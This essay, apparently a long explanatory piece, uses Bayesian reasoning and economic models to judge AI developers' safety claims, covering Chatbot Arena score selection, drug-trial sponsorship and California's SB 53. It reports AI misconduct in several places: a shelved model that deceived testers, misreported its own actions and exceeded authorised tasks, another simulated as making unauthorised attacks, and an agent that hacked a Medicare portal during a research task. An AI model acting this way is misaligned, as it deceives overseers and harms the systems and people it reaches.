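A statement can fail this condition in two ways. You may already think *p* more likely than not, or the source may make more errors in one direction, like a medical test that gives more false positives than false negatives. If the only problem is that *p* was likelier or less likely to begin with, Barnett corrects for it with Bayes' theorem:

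$$P(p \mid S(p)) = \frac{\text{ER} \times P(p)}{\text{ER} \times P(p) + (1 - \text{ER}) \times P(\text{not-}p)}$$

Suppose you think there is a 70% chance of rain, and a source with an expected reliability of 3/4 tells you that it will rain. You should now be 0.525 / 0.6 = 87.5% confident. If the source is biased towards one answer, this calculation doesn't apply, and you have to work out separately how often it would say "rain" on wet days and on dry ones.

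### When self-praise counts

A source's claim that it is reliable can deserve less confidence than its claims about other things, even if it is not biased in its own favor. Barnett shows this with another visitor, Carol, whose island has only knights, who are always right, and fools, who answer at random. She meets a stranger who is equally likely to be either. If he tells her that another islander, also equally likely to be either, is a knight, she should be 3/4 confident that this is true. If he tells her that he himself is a knight, she should be only 2/3 confident.

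This is because only fools make errors on this island. A fool who is wrong about someone else may call a fool a knight or a knight a fool, but his only possible error about himself is to say he is a knight. Self-assessments therefore contain as many errors as other statements, but every error is flattering. If the stranger tells Carol that he is a fool, however, she can be certain of it, because no knight would say so.

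Barnett adds that self-praise can sometimes be *more* credible than a source's other statements. In his 2013 draft he says that for a source that is either perfect (a knight) or guessing (a fool), this happens once expected reliability (ER) exceeds 5/6, and he leaves the proof as an exercise. Self-praise seems instead to have the advantage only when ER is below 2/3. "I am a knight" has a likelihood ratio of 2, because knights always say it and fools say it half the time. The ratio for the source's other statements is ER / (1 − ER), which exceeds 2 once ER exceeds 2/3. If a stranger has an 80% chance of being a knight, his ER is 0.9. His saying that he is a knight raises the 80% to 89%, but his saying anything else that was 80% likely would raise its probability to 97%.

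In Carol's case, self-praise still does some good. The stranger's expected reliability was 3/4, and once she is 2/3 confident that he is a knight, it is 5/6. That changes if the island also has knaves, who are always wrong. Raymond, who asked a stranger this question in the previous section, had no idea which of the three kinds he was talking to. If he gives each a chance of 1/3, the answer "yes" has these effects:

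1. A knight is certain to say yes, a knave is certain to say yes, and a fool has a 1/2 chance of saying it, so the overall chance of a yes is 1/3 + 1/3 + 1/6 = 5/6.
2. The chance that the stranger is a knight rises from 1/3 to 2/5. The chance that he is a knave also rises from 1/3 to 2/5, and the chance that he is a fool falls to 1/5.
3. His expected reliability is now 2/5 × 100% + 2/5 × 0% + 1/5 × 50% = 1/2, exactly what it was before.

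Raymond now has reason to think the stranger is less likely to be a fool, but no more reason to believe the next thing the man tells him. Barnett shows that this holds quite generally. If your doubts about a source are symmetrical, so that you think it just as likely to be right 80% of the time as 20%, and likewise for every other pair of rates that add up to 100%, then almost nothing favourable that it says about itself will raise its expected reliability. The exceptions are peculiar claims that a company is unlikely to make in a system card. For example, a source with six equally likely rates of being right (0%, 20%, 40% and so on up to 100%) could raise its expected reliability from 50% to about 63% by saying that its rate is 100%, 80% or 0%. A source that is always wrong could never say this, because it would be true.

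Self-praise helps a source you already somewhat trust, but only slightly. Suppose Raymond starts with a 0.6 chance that the stranger is a knight, 0.1 that he is a knave and 0.3 that he is a fool. The expected reliability is then 0.6 + 0.15 = 0.75. After a yes, the three chances are about 0.71, 0.12 and 0.18, so the expected reliability rises to about 0.79, although the stranger is also more likely to be a knave.

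### A developer that may be candid or promotional

People usually worry that AI companies would call a model safe whatever they had found. Few suspect them of answering at random or of always saying the opposite of the truth. The statement "our system is safe" is therefore very far from neutral.

Suppose a reader starts out 70% confident that a new system is safe. The reader thinks the developer is equally likely to be candid or promotional, whether or not the system is safe. A candid developer reports "safe" if the system is safe and "unsafe" if it isn't. A promotional developer always reports "safe". The first column of the table gives the initial probability of each of the four possibilities.

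| | At the start | After the developer reports "safe" | After the system also passes an outside test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe system, candid developer | 0.35 | 0.41 | 0.48 |
| Safe system, promotional developer | 0.35 | 0.41 | 0.48 |
| Unsafe system, candid developer | 0.15 | 0 | 0 |
| Unsafe system, promotional developer | 0.15 | 0.18 | 0.05 |
| **System is safe** | **0.70** | **0.82** | **0.95** |
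| **Developer is candid** | **0.50** | **0.41** | **0.48** |

The developer now reports that the system is safe. This rules out the third possibility, because a candid developer with an unsafe system would have said it was unsafe. The other three probabilities add up to 0.85, and dividing each by 0.85 gives the second column. If the system is safe, the developer is certain to call it safe. If it is unsafe, the developer will call it safe only if the developer is promotional, which has a probability of 1/2. The likelihood ratio of the report is therefore 2, so the report is evidence of safety and should raise the reader's probability that the system is safe from 70% to 82%.

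The reader should also trust the developer slightly less than before. All promotional developers report "safe", but only 70% of candid ones do, so the chance that the developer is candid falls from 0.50 to 0.41. The reader can't yet tell a candid developer with a safe system from a promotional one, so the same reduction applies to both, though this may seem unfair to the candid developer.

Treating the report as unbiased would make the reader much too confident that the system is safe. A candid developer is always right, and a promotional one is right only when the system is safe, so the developer's expected reliability on this question is 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.7 = 0.85. Putting 0.85 into Barnett's formula for unbiased sources would make the reader 93% confident that the system is safe, when the right figure is 82%. A developer can have an excellent record of accurate safety reports just because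 most of its systems were safe.

Next, an outside laboratory tests the system. Suppose that 90% of safe systems and 20% of unsafe ones pass this test, and that the test's mistakes are unrelated to the developer's (which is often untrue). A pass then has a likelihood ratio of 0.9 / 0.2 = 4.5, more than twice that of the developer's report. The system passes, and the reader's confidence rises to 95%. It would be the same if the two pieces of evidence had arrived in the opposite order.

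The pass also raises the chance that the developer is candid from 0.41 to 0.48. No number of passes could raise it above its starting value of 0.50, because both kinds of developer give the same report about a safe system. A failed test would have had a much larger effect, lowering the chance that the system is safe to 0.37 and the chance that the developer is candid to 0.18. Outside tests can therefore do little to show that a developer is candid as long as all its systems are safe, though they can reveal a promotional one.

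If the developer repeats its report, readers should not change their estimate. Both kinds of developer would repeat it, so the second report has a likelihood ratio of 1. A reader who treated five press releases as new evidence each time, and doubled the odds for each, would end up nearly 99% sure that the system was safe, when the single report behind them supports only 82%.

The result in this example depends heavily on the figure of 1/2 for candour, which the reader had to supply. In this set-up the likelihood ratio of a "safe" report is 1 divided by the chance that the developer is promotional. If the reader puts that chance at 10%, the ratio is 10 and the report raises the probability of "safe" from 70% to 96%. If the reader puts it at 90%, the ratio is about 1.1 and the probability rises only to 72%. Hume's and Reid's followers could therefore agree on all of the arithmetic and still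 disagree about the system, because they start with different estimates of the developer's candour. Evidence about the developer from other sources would help them.

A candid developer can also be wrong because its tests are bad. Suppose its tests miss one unsafe system in five. The chance that an unsafe system gets a "safe" report is then 0.6 instead of 0.5, and a reader who sees such a report should be just under 80% confident that the system is safe. In this case the possibility of poor testing lowers the reader's confidence less than the possibility of dishonesty does, but the reverse would be true for a developer with a good reputation and crude tests.

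### Judging the source by the claim

In the example, one report changed the reader's opinion of both the system and the developer. Philosophers have built general models of this process. *The Bi-directional Relationship between Source Characteristics and Message Content* (Collins, Hahn and colleagues, 2018) describes two of them and compares them with how people behave.

In the model of Luc Bovens and Stephan Hartmann, a source is either fully reliable and reports the truth, or unreliable and reports at random, as if flipping a coin. A plausible report should make you trust the source more, and an implausible one less. Suppose you think a source is 50% likely to be reliable. If it tells you something you thought 70% likely, your confidence in the claim should rise to 87.5%, and the chance that the source is reliable rises to 58%. If it tells you something you thought only 10% likely, your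 confidence in the claim should rise to 25%, but the chance that the source is reliable falls to 17%.

The model also allows for unreliable sources that lean towards one answer. The extreme case is the promotional developer, which calls every system safe. If the reader thinks a system is 70% likely to be safe, hearing "safe" raises their opinion of a source that would say it less than 70% of the time when unreliable, and lowers their opinion of one that would say it more often. The same statement therefore raises their opinion of a coin-flipping source and lowers their opinion of the developer.

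The model Erik Olsson developed with Staffan Angere lets a source's reliability range from always right to always wrong. Someone who uses it may come to treat a source's claim as evidence that the claim is false. Collins and colleagues give the example of a used-car dealer whose recommendation of one car makes you prefer the other.

Researchers tested both models by asking people to rate their belief in claims from 0 to 10, then to imagine hearing the claims from a particular person and rate them again. For example, some participants heard that valium is among the best remedies for a severe cough from Michael, a clinical nurse specialist, and others heard it from Michael, a drug addict. Across all the topics, reliable speakers raised belief by about 1.8 points and unreliable ones lowered it by about 0.7. If people had treated unreliable speakers as simple coin-flippers, their belief should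 have stayed the same, so the result favours Olsson's model. The drop was larger in a second sample, at about 1.7 points.

Other participants rated the speakers instead. An unsurprising claim, such as that drinking plenty of fluids is good for a cough, raised the speaker's rating by about half a point in both samples. A surprising claim lowered it by about 1.1 points in the first sample, but in the second the drop was too small to distinguish from no effect. An experiment by Madsen, Hahn and Pilditch on sources that may share a background supported Bovens and Hartmann's account of how people revise their view of a source, so psychologists have not settled which model fits people better.

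Judging a source partly by whether its claims are plausible is reasonable, but it can go badly wrong. Collins and colleagues connect it with political polarisation, in which each party treats the other's evidence as a reason to believe the opposite. Something similar could happen with safety reports. Under Bovens and Hartmann's coin-flip model, two readers who both start by giving a developer a 50% chance of being reliable could draw opposite conclusions about it from the same "safe" report, without checking anything. A reader who was already 90% confident that the system is safe would raise that chance to 64%, and a reader who was 30% confident would lower it to 38%.

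Simulations by Ulrike Hahn and other researchers suggest that this kind of updating achieves little by itself. Their simulated reader received ten reports from one source and revised its trust after each, using Olsson's model. It ended up hardly more accurate than a reader that never changed its trust. When the source always lied, a reader that began with mild trust didn't discover the lies, because it came to believe the first few reports and the later ones agreed with them. Readers judged the source much better when they knew beforehand how often claims of that kind were true, at least when such claims were nearly always true or nearly always false. This is a milder form of Roxanne's problem. A long run of consistent system cards shows very little about the company unless the reader has some independent idea of how many of its models were safe.

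### Admissions against interest

In the worked example, only a candid developer ever reports "unsafe", so a reader of such a report would have known both that the system was unsafe and that the developer was honest. A developer can show candour only when it has something bad to report. Similarly, courts have long treated statements that damage the speaker as more believable than statements that help the speaker, because people seldom say damaging things about themselves unless they are true.

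OpenAI made an admission of this kind on 28 September 2026, when it confirmed that it would not release a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). The company had planned to launch it in October. According to Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, the model behaved more deceptively in internal tests than its predecessor, and in some tests it did not accurately disclose what it had done. It also tended to go beyond its authorised tasks without checking back. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said that it "didn't quite meet the bar" on these points.

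The decision went against OpenAI's commercial interests. Digital Trends' *OpenAI cancels its next AI model because it couldn’t be trusted* describes the model as better than the current GPT-6 Astra in several ways, including writing and doing complex jobs alone. The Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'* notes that the cancellation came a day before OpenAI's annual developer conference. A company would normally want a new product to show at such an event.

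Suppose 1 in 100 developers with a sound model would cancel it and say it had failed on safety, and 30 in 100 with a faulty model would do so. The admission would then have a likelihood ratio of 30 in favour of the fault. These figures are invented, but it's hard to think of realistic ones that would bring the ratio close to 2, the ratio for an ordinary "safe" report. Even a reader who thinks very little of OpenAI should believe that GPT-6.1 Astra had problems of roughly this kind.

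A sceptic can reply that an admission may itself be promotional. Jain also told reporters, according to Rai, that OpenAI keeps a particularly high bar for models it releases to users, so the announcement of a failure also advertised the company's standards. OpenAI had reasons to want such publicity at the time. Digital Trends mentions a Senate subcommittee hearing that week on AI agents acting out of control, and a lawsuit Florida's attorney general had been pursuing against the company since June. OpenAI may also have given up less than it appears, since it hopes to reuse the underlying base model for later versions of GPT-6.

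Suppose, in the worked example, that promotional developers also sometimes admit faults because it makes them look responsible. They do so for half of their unsafe systems. They also do so for 2% of their safe ones, perhaps because they are cancelling a product for another reason and prefer to credit their high standards. With the same starting odds as before, an admission makes it 97% likely that the system is unsafe and 65% likely that the developer is candid. If promotional developers admitted faults in all their unsafe systems, the probability that the system is unsafe would hardly change, but the probability that the developer is candid would fall to 49%, about what it was before the admission.

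So the sceptic's reply is a good objection to concluding that OpenAI is candid, but it gives little reason to doubt that the model was faulty. The more a company gains by admitting a fault, the weaker the admission is as evidence of its honesty, and the less it should count in the company's favour when it next calls a model safe.

An admission also deserves extra credit only for the parts that are damaging to the company. Jain told the *Wall Street Journal* that the model did worse than the previous version on two safety evaluations, but the Free Press Journal points out that the newspaper did not report which ones. That comparison reflects badly on the cancelled model but well on GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI was already selling, so it deserves no extra credit as evidence that GPT-6 Astra is safe. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* mentions that the UK AI Security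 Institute found GPT-6 Astra more likely than two earlier OpenAI models to carry out unauthorised attacks in simulations. OpenAI's admission about the cancelled model therefore gives no extra reason to believe that its released models stay within their limits.

The press coverage also adds less than its volume suggests. Rai, Mint, Digital Trends and the Free Press Journal all draw on the *Wall Street Journal*'s interview with Jain, so they count as one report from OpenAI on whether the model had these faults.

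## How incentives and selection shape what developers report

When OpenAI released its model o3 in April 2025, it reported that o3 and an older model, o1, had both scored 59% on a test of troubleshooting laboratory work with viruses. OpenAI used a form of the test in which the model picks a single correct answer. SecureBio, which designed the test, later ran both models on a harder form, where they had to find all the correct answers, and o3 scored 44% to o1's 35%. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) suggests that the first form may have been too easy to show the difference. Readers who saw only OpenAI's scores could easily have concluded that o3 would be no more help than o1 to someone making a biological weapon.

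OpenAI stated which form it had used, and SecureBio had not yet published its recommended method. Readers could get the wrong impression without anyone having been dishonest.

Google's report on Gemini 2.5 Pro left out something else. It compared the model's scores on chemical and biological tests only with those of earlier Gemini models, so readers could see that the new model was better but not whether it was good enough to worry about. Reed and colleagues added human experts' scores from other publications. The model beat the experts on three of the six tests and was plausibly within the margin of error on the rest. (On the virology test, the experts had taken the harder form, so that comparison flatters the model.)

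A report can mislead even if every sentence in it is true, because the developer chooses which tests, comparisons and results to include. Economists have studied what readers can learn when the person making that choice has a stake in it.

### Claims that nobody can check

In *Strategic Information Transmission* (1982), Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel asked how much a listener can learn from a better-informed speaker whose goals differ slightly from the listener's. They assumed that the speaker faces no penalty for lying and that the listener can't check what the speaker says. Economists call this kind of communication cheap talk.

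Suppose a model's safety is a number from 0 to 100, all equally likely, which only the developer knows. A customer wants to give the model as many units of freedom as its safety number, so a model at 50 should get 50 units. The developer always wants the customer to give it 10 more. If customers believed the developer's reports, the developer would report 60 for a model at 50. Customers would learn to subtract 10, the developer would start adding 20, and soon customers could learn nothing from the reports.

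Vaguer reports can stay honest even when the developer has a reason to exaggerate. Suppose the developer calls models above 30 "safe" and models below 30 "risky". Customers give a "risky" model 15 units of freedom, the average for that range, and a "safe" model 65. A developer with a model at 20 would like 30 units, so it does better by calling the model "risky", because 15 is closer to 30 than 65 is. A developer with a model at exactly 30 would like 40 units, which is halfway between 15 and 65, so it has no reason to prefer either word.

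Customers therefore learn something, but they can't tell a model at 35 from one at 95. This is the most they can learn when the gap between what the developer wants and what the customer wants is 10 units. If the developer wanted at least 25 units more than the customer, customers would learn nothing from what it says. The promotional developer of the previous section, who calls every system safe, is the extreme case.

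Lying carries some risk for real developers, since employees know the facts and customers eventually use the product. The model fits best where a claim is too vague for anyone to prove false, such as "We test our models carefully for bias."

### When silence is bad news

In separate 1981 papers, Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom studied the opposite situation, in which the speaker can stay silent but can't lie, for example because anyone can verify a published result. They reached a surprisingly optimistic conclusion. Suppose a developer's model has a safety score of 20, 40, 60 or 80, each equally likely, and the developer wants readers to think as well of the model as possible.

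1. If no developer published, readers would assume the average, 50. Developers with 60 or 80 would therefore publish.
2. Readers would then know that a silent developer has 20 or 40, and would assume 30. A developer with 40 would publish too.
3. Only developers with 20 would still be silent, and readers would know exactly what their silence meant.

The argument depends on readers knowing that the developer has a score. Suppose instead that half of all developers never ran the test, that their models are average, and that they can't prove they have no result. Developers with 60 or 80 still publish. The silent group now includes all the developers with untested models as well as those who scored 20 or 40, and readers can't tell them apart. The average for this group is about 43, so a developer with 40 does better by staying silent, and one with 20 does much better.

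The reasoning also fails if publishing is expensive, gives away trade secrets or helps attackers, or if readers don't notice the omission, don't care about it, or disagree about which results are good.

Incentives and selection make it hard to interpret the gaps that Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) found in *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* They examined 186 reports that developers published with their models and 248 later sources, 211 of which came entirely from outside the developers. They scored each one on seven topics, including bias, privacy, environmental costs and the working conditions of people who label data or moderate content. A score of 0 meant no evaluation, 1 meant a vague mention, and 3 meant enough detail to understand the result. Developers' reports averaged 0.77 and third-party evaluations averaged 2.64.

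Part of that difference comes from the study's design. Reuel and colleagues found most of the outside studies by searching for each topic and kept only peer-reviewed papers, so a study of bias would nearly always include some detail about bias. A developer's report got a 0 for every topic it left out. The scores also measure how detailed a report is, not how good the testing was. The comparison shows that a reader who wants to know about bias will usually learn little from the developer, but not that outsiders are three times as good at testing for it.

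The changes over time are more informative. The average score for detail on environmental costs fell from 2.25 for models released in the third quarter of 2022 to 0.18 for models released three years later. Different companies released models in those two quarters, but some companies also began reporting less detail. Meta reported bias tests in detail for its early Llama models and mentioned them only vaguely for its most recent release. The decline isn't uniform, though. The average score for detail on bias across all developers rose from 0.32 to 1.09 between the second and third quarters of 2025.

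Reuel and colleagues also interviewed ten people from companies and non-profits that develop models. One explained that the environment had become "a touchy subject", so companies that didn't want to look bad reported nothing. Developers' earlier reports show that they can measure their environmental impact, so readers have some reason to treat silence on the subject as Grossman and Milgrom recommend. But readers can't tell why a developer has reported nothing about bias. One interviewee thought bias depended so heavily on context that no suitable tests existed, while another admitted that their company played the subject down because of the political climate.

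Developers can also omit information with little consequence when too few customers ask for it. One company interviewee said that evaluations often run only if they help sell the product, affect business measures or are legally required. Only 8% of developers' reports mentioned the labour of data workers and moderators. Outsiders could do little to fill that gap, because they don't know whom the company hired or what it paid them.

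Testing for chemical and biological risks is a more favourable case, since developers do publish results and experts read them closely. Reed and colleagues compared three reports from spring 2025, on o3, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, with STREAM, a checklist for such reporting that they had helped to write. They chose these reports partly because they were unusually detailed. Sixteen of the 23 criteria were met, fully or in part, by at least one report, but no single account of a test met nearly as many. The best on Claude Opus 4 met 11 of 23, and the best on Gemini 2.5 Pro met 5 of the 19 that applied.

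None of the reports met the other seven criteria. Among other things, they included no example questions, no full account of how testers got the model's best performance, and no concrete statement of which results would have changed the company's conclusion. Security may explain some of this, because a sample question about weapons could help someone who intends harm, but it less obviously explains the missing statement about results. The companies could not have followed STREAM, which came out after their reports, and Reed and colleagues have the impression that reports in general have become more detailed over time.

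### The best of many scores

Selection can mislead even when the developer publishes a number that anyone could verify. Test scores vary by luck, and a developer that runs a test several times and publishes the highest score is partly publishing its luck. If a model's true score is *μ* and the random error has a standard deviation of *σ*, the average best score from *n* independent runs is

$$\mathbb{E}[\text{best of } n] = \mu + c_n \sigma$$

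where *c* grows with the number of runs. For errors that follow a bell curve, it is 0 for one run, 0.56 for two and 1.54 for ten.

The second column of the table applies this to a model with a true score of 70 and a standard deviation of 2. The other columns use the outside test from the previous section, which a safe system has a 90% chance of passing and an unsafe one a 20% chance. Here each run is independent and has those same chances, and the tester reports a pass if any run succeeds.

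| Runs | Average best score | Chance that an unsafe system passes at least once | Likelihood ratio of a reported pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70.0 | 20% | 4.5 |
| 2 | 71.1 | 36% | 2.8 |
| 5 | 72.3 | 67% | 1.5 |
| 10 | 73.1 | 89% | 1.1 |
| 27 | 74.0 | 99.8% | 1.0 |

Readers who knew the number of runs could correct for it by subtracting the expected effect of luck, but those who think they are seeing a single attempt won't know to do so.

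Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, argued that something like this had happened at Chatbot Arena, the best-known public ranking of chat models. Visitors to the site type a request, see answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. The site turns the votes into scores with the Bradley–Terry model, in which the chance that model A beats model B depends only on the gap between their scores *R*:

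$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{(R_B - R_A)/400}}$$

A lead of 100 points means winning about 64% of the votes.

The researchers analysed about 2 million of these contests, covering 243 models from 42 providers. They also collected random contests between January and March 2025 to see which unreleased models were taking part. Meta had 27 private variants on the site before its Llama 4 release, and Google had 10. Providers didn't have to publish the scores of variants they dropped.

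How much this helped them is disputed. Singh and colleagues simulated the effect but report the result inconsistently, giving a gain of about 100 points from testing 10 variants in one place and about 50 points from testing 20 in another. LMArena, which runs the site, objects in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* that the simulation depends on an arbitrary assumption about how much variants differ. LMArena estimates a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes.

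Singh and colleagues also tested this on the real site. They entered two identical copies of one model, which scored 1052 and 1069, with four other models ranked between them. LMArena correctly replies that the difference is within the expected noise because the margins of error overlap, but a provider exploits that noise when it publishes only its best score. The margins were about 21 points either way. If they are 95% margins, the standard deviation is about 11, and the best of 27 identical copies would on average score about 21 points too high. Four times as many votes would halve that error, so LMArena's lower figure is believable for models with plenty of votes.

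Much larger gains would require variants that differ in quality. In a second trial, two versions of a larger model scored 1097 and 1059, and some of that gap may have reflected a real difference between them. LMArena argues that it is good to help providers find their best model, and for customers it often is. The ranking can still be unfair to a rival that entered only one model and had to accept its score. The programmer Simon Willison complained that LMArena's first public reply, which stressed that the site publishes scores only for released models, did not address this cherry-picking.

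The two sides also disagree about who could test several private models. Singh and colleagues saw none from academic laboratories and inferred that only some providers knew they could test several. LMArena answers that its policy has been public since March 2024 and that any provider may submit as many variants as capacity allows. Both sides have an interest in the dispute. Several of the researchers work at Cohere, which has its own models in the ranking, as they acknowledge.

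LMArena's best point is that the luck that helped a variant get chosen won't carry over to later votes, so the excess in its score shrinks as new votes come in. If a provider had tested more than 10 variants in parallel, LMArena planned to mark the model's score as provisional until the model had received 2,000 votes after its release. Scoring a model on fresh data is a good general remedy for selection, and developers could apply it to their own tests by choosing a model on one set of questions and reporting its score on another.

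### Fixing a model and testing it again

Developers test models largely to improve them. They find a fault, fix it, test again and publish the last result. This is reasonable because customers will use the last version, but the fix and the second test determine whether the last score means what readers think.

Suppose a model gives dangerous answers to 20 of 100 test requests, which stand in for the millions that users might make. One developer trains the model to refuse those 20 requests. On the retest it passes all 100, but it still fails about 20 of 100 new requests. A second developer notices that most of the failures involve requests disguised as translation, and trains the model to recognise the disguise. On the retest it fails 2 of the original 100 requests, and it fails 3 of 100 new ones. If both developers publish only the retest, the first looks slightly better.

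Singh and colleagues trained a model on mixtures containing different amounts of data from Chatbot Arena and tested it on ArenaHard, a fixed set of requests similar to those on the site. Raising the share of Arena data from zero to 70% increased the model's win rate from 23.5% to 49.9%, with limited benefit on other tasks. LMArena points out that ArenaHard has only 500 items and uses an AI model as its judge, so the result can't be read as a gain on the live ranking. Even so, the training clearly improved this one score far more than it improved the model overall.

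A retest is good evidence if it uses new questions of the same kind and the developer kept them out of training. Reporting the first score also helps, because it gives some idea of how common faults were before anyone looked for them. The number of rounds matters too, because even a developer that never trains on the questions will eventually pass by luck if it keeps making small changes and testing again. If it publishes only after the model passes, readers will see a favorable result almost regardless of what the model is like. Stating beforehand which result would stop the release would help, but Reed and colleagues found no such statement in any of the three reports.

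### What drug trials show about sponsorship

Nobody has compared enough AI evaluations to measure how much a developer's stake in the results changes them. Medicine has much better data, because drug companies have paid for thousands of trials and most published trials declare their funding. *Industry sponsorship and research outcome*, a 2017 Cochrane review by Andreas Lundh and colleagues, combined 75 papers comparing industry-sponsored studies of drugs and medical devices with other studies. According to *Epistemic Corruption, the Pharmaceutical Industry, and the Body of Medical Science*, these papers covered more than 8,000 trials.

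Sponsored studies were 1.27 times as likely as independent ones to find that the sponsor's product worked (95% confidence interval 1.17 to 1.37). If 60 in 100 independent studies had favourable results, about 76 in 100 sponsored ones would. Sponsored studies were also 1.34 times as likely to reach a favourable overall conclusion (1.19 to 1.51), though the reviewers rated the evidence for this as low quality. Only four papers had data on harms, and the estimate was too imprecise to be useful.

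Using standard checks of method, the reviewers found no difference between sponsored and other studies in how well they assigned patients to treatments at random or followed them up. Sponsored studies were better at keeping patients and doctors unaware of who was getting which treatment, but their conclusions agreed less often with their own results. The reviewers concluded that there is an industry bias that standard checks don't detect.

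Bias may not explain all of the difference, because the review compares studies that different people chose to run. Two invented cases show why. In both, half the drugs in independent trials work, and trials give favourable results for 90% of the drugs that work and 30% of those that don't. So 60 in 100 independent trials have favourable results.

In the first case, companies run equally honest trials but choose drugs more carefully, so that 77 in 100 work. They get about 76 favourable results per 100 drugs, and a favourable result still has a likelihood ratio of 3. In the second case, only half the companies' drugs work, but the companies design their trials so that 62% of the useless drugs also get favourable results. They again get about 76 favourable results per 100 drugs, but the likelihood ratio is only about 1.5. The figure of 1.27 fits both cases equally, although a doctor should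 trust the results much more in the first.

There is other evidence that companies influence results. *The intersections of industry with the health research enterprise* cites a 2006 overview of trials, which found that most industry-funded ones compared the drug with a placebo, another of the company's own products or a different dose of the same drug. Such a trial can be entirely honest and still not show whether a competitor's drug is better. Medical Xpress' *Industry funding biases drug trial studies in favor of sponsors' products* (2017) reports other possible routes listed by the Cochrane authors, including the framing of questions, the analysis of data and "spin" in the conclusions. However, not all studies find a link between sponsorship and good results. *Association of industry sponsorship and positive outcome in randomised controlled trials* mentions 11 studies of surgery, of which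 5 found a link and 6 did not.

The comparison suggests that readers should discount a developer's favourable results but not ignore them, even when the methods are careful. It can't show how large the discount should be for AI. A developer usually runs its own safety tests on a product it has already spent heavily to build, and it has more freedom than a drug company to decide afterwards which tests to report.

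### The Medicare portal and the timing of bad news

Developers also choose when to report. On 19 June 2026, Australian time, an OpenAI agent (a model that carries out tasks on its own) hacked into a website that publishes statistics about Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI had asked the agent to research medical spending as part of an internal test. OpenAI did not notify the government until 10 September.

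Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* reconstructs events from almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that the government later released. OpenAI's security team had recorded the incident by 12 August, after a review of billions of training and test runs. Twenty-nine days later it emailed a Services Australia address meant for security tips from the public. The agency noticed the email after almost 36 hours, confirmed the fault on 15 September and took the portal offline that evening.

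ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’* reports that OpenAI explained the gap between August and September by saying it had been "validating and investigating the facts". Prime Minister Anthony Albanese called both the delay and the way OpenAI gave notice unacceptable. The delay is weak evidence about OpenAI's motives, because a company might take a month either to check a strange finding carefully or to put off sharing bad news. But OpenAI could have sent a short warning first and the details later, and the portal stayed open without its owner knowing about the fault that OpenAI already knew about.

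The harm seems to have been small. OpenAI said it had found no evidence of access to patient records, and Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* reports that Deputy Prime Minister Richard Marles described the impact as relatively minor. Services Australia could check OpenAI's account independently, and its staff searched their own logs for anything the agent had done beyond what the email described.

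The case shows why outsiders can't infer bad news from a company's silence about incidents, as Grossman and Milgrom would. Nobody in Canberra knew in August that OpenAI had anything to disclose, so its silence couldn't count against it. Anyone who judged OpenAI's agents that month by publicly known incidents would have missed this one. If companies typically take months to find and report an incident, the recent part of their record will always look better than it was.

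The recipient of bad news may also want to keep it quiet. On 18 September, a Services Australia security official wrote that he would ask OpenAI to publish nothing about the breach without mutual agreement. The prime minister's office did not learn of the breach until the next day, nine days after the email. OpenAI was responsible for most of the delay, but the government added to it.

### Penalties for false statements

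Punishing lies gives developers a reason to report truthfully. California did this in September 2025 with SB 53, a law that applies to developers of models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) prohibits these developers from making a "materially false or misleading statement" about catastrophic risk from their models or about how they manage it. Those with annual revenues above $500 million must also not mislead the public about whether they follow their own published safety frameworks.

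The rule exempts statements that were "made in good faith and reasonable under the circumstances". Both conditions have to hold, so the exemption would not cover a careless statement that the company sincerely believed, or a reasonable-sounding one that it knew to be false.

The exception matters most for overall judgements. If a company writes that it ran a certain test and the model failed 3% of the time, records can show that this was false. If it writes that the risk of catastrophe is low, it can usually point to some reasonable argument, and a prosecutor would have to show that the company didn't believe its conclusion or had no good grounds for it. The law therefore gives readers more reason to believe specific claims than general ones. Because the law also covers "misleading" statements, it may apply to some selective reporting, such as publishing only the one reassuring result out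 of ten, but it doesn't define when selection becomes misleading.

The rule is narrow. It defines a catastrophic risk as one of contributing to death or serious injury for more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. It does not cover false claims about bias, energy use or a system's ranking, although other laws may.

The Medicare incident would probably fall outside the reporting rules too. SB 53 gives developers 15 days to tell California's Office of Emergency Services about a "critical safety incident", but most of the definition requires death, injury or catastrophic harm. The remaining part covers a model that deceives its own developer in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk, and the published accounts of the incident don't describe that. The law also doesn't require developers to notify the owner of a hacked website.

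The fines are small for companies of this size. Counsel Stack's *California § 22757.15* (2026) gives a maximum of $1 million per violation, in a clause that names only large developers. A company with $500 million in annual revenue takes in almost $10 million a week, so a false statement that prevented a one-week product delay could easily be worth more than the fine. An analysis for the California Assembly shows that amendments cut the maximum from $10 million and added the good-faith exception. A lawsuit could do a company more harm than the fine, through bad publicity and the documents it would have to hand over.

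Even a modest deterrent could make a report stronger evidence. In the earlier example, half of all developers were promotional, and a "safe" report had a likelihood ratio of 2. If the law made half of the promotional developers candid, the ratio would rise to 4. A reader who was 70% confident that the system is safe would then be 90% confident after reading the report, rather than 82%.

A company could also respond by saying less. Commenters on the LessWrong post *What SB 53, California's new AI law, does* debated whether punishing false statements about catastrophic risk would encourage companies to avoid the subject. One said companies already had reasons to avoid it, and another thought the penalty would do more good than harm as long as companies had to say something sufficiently detailed. SB 53 does require large developers to publish summaries of their risk assessments and the results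 when they release a model. They may redact trade secrets and security details, but must keep the original for five years and, as far as those concerns allow, describe what they removed and why. For models it uses only internally, like the agent in the Medicare case, a company sends the summaries confidentially to the Office of Emergency Services.

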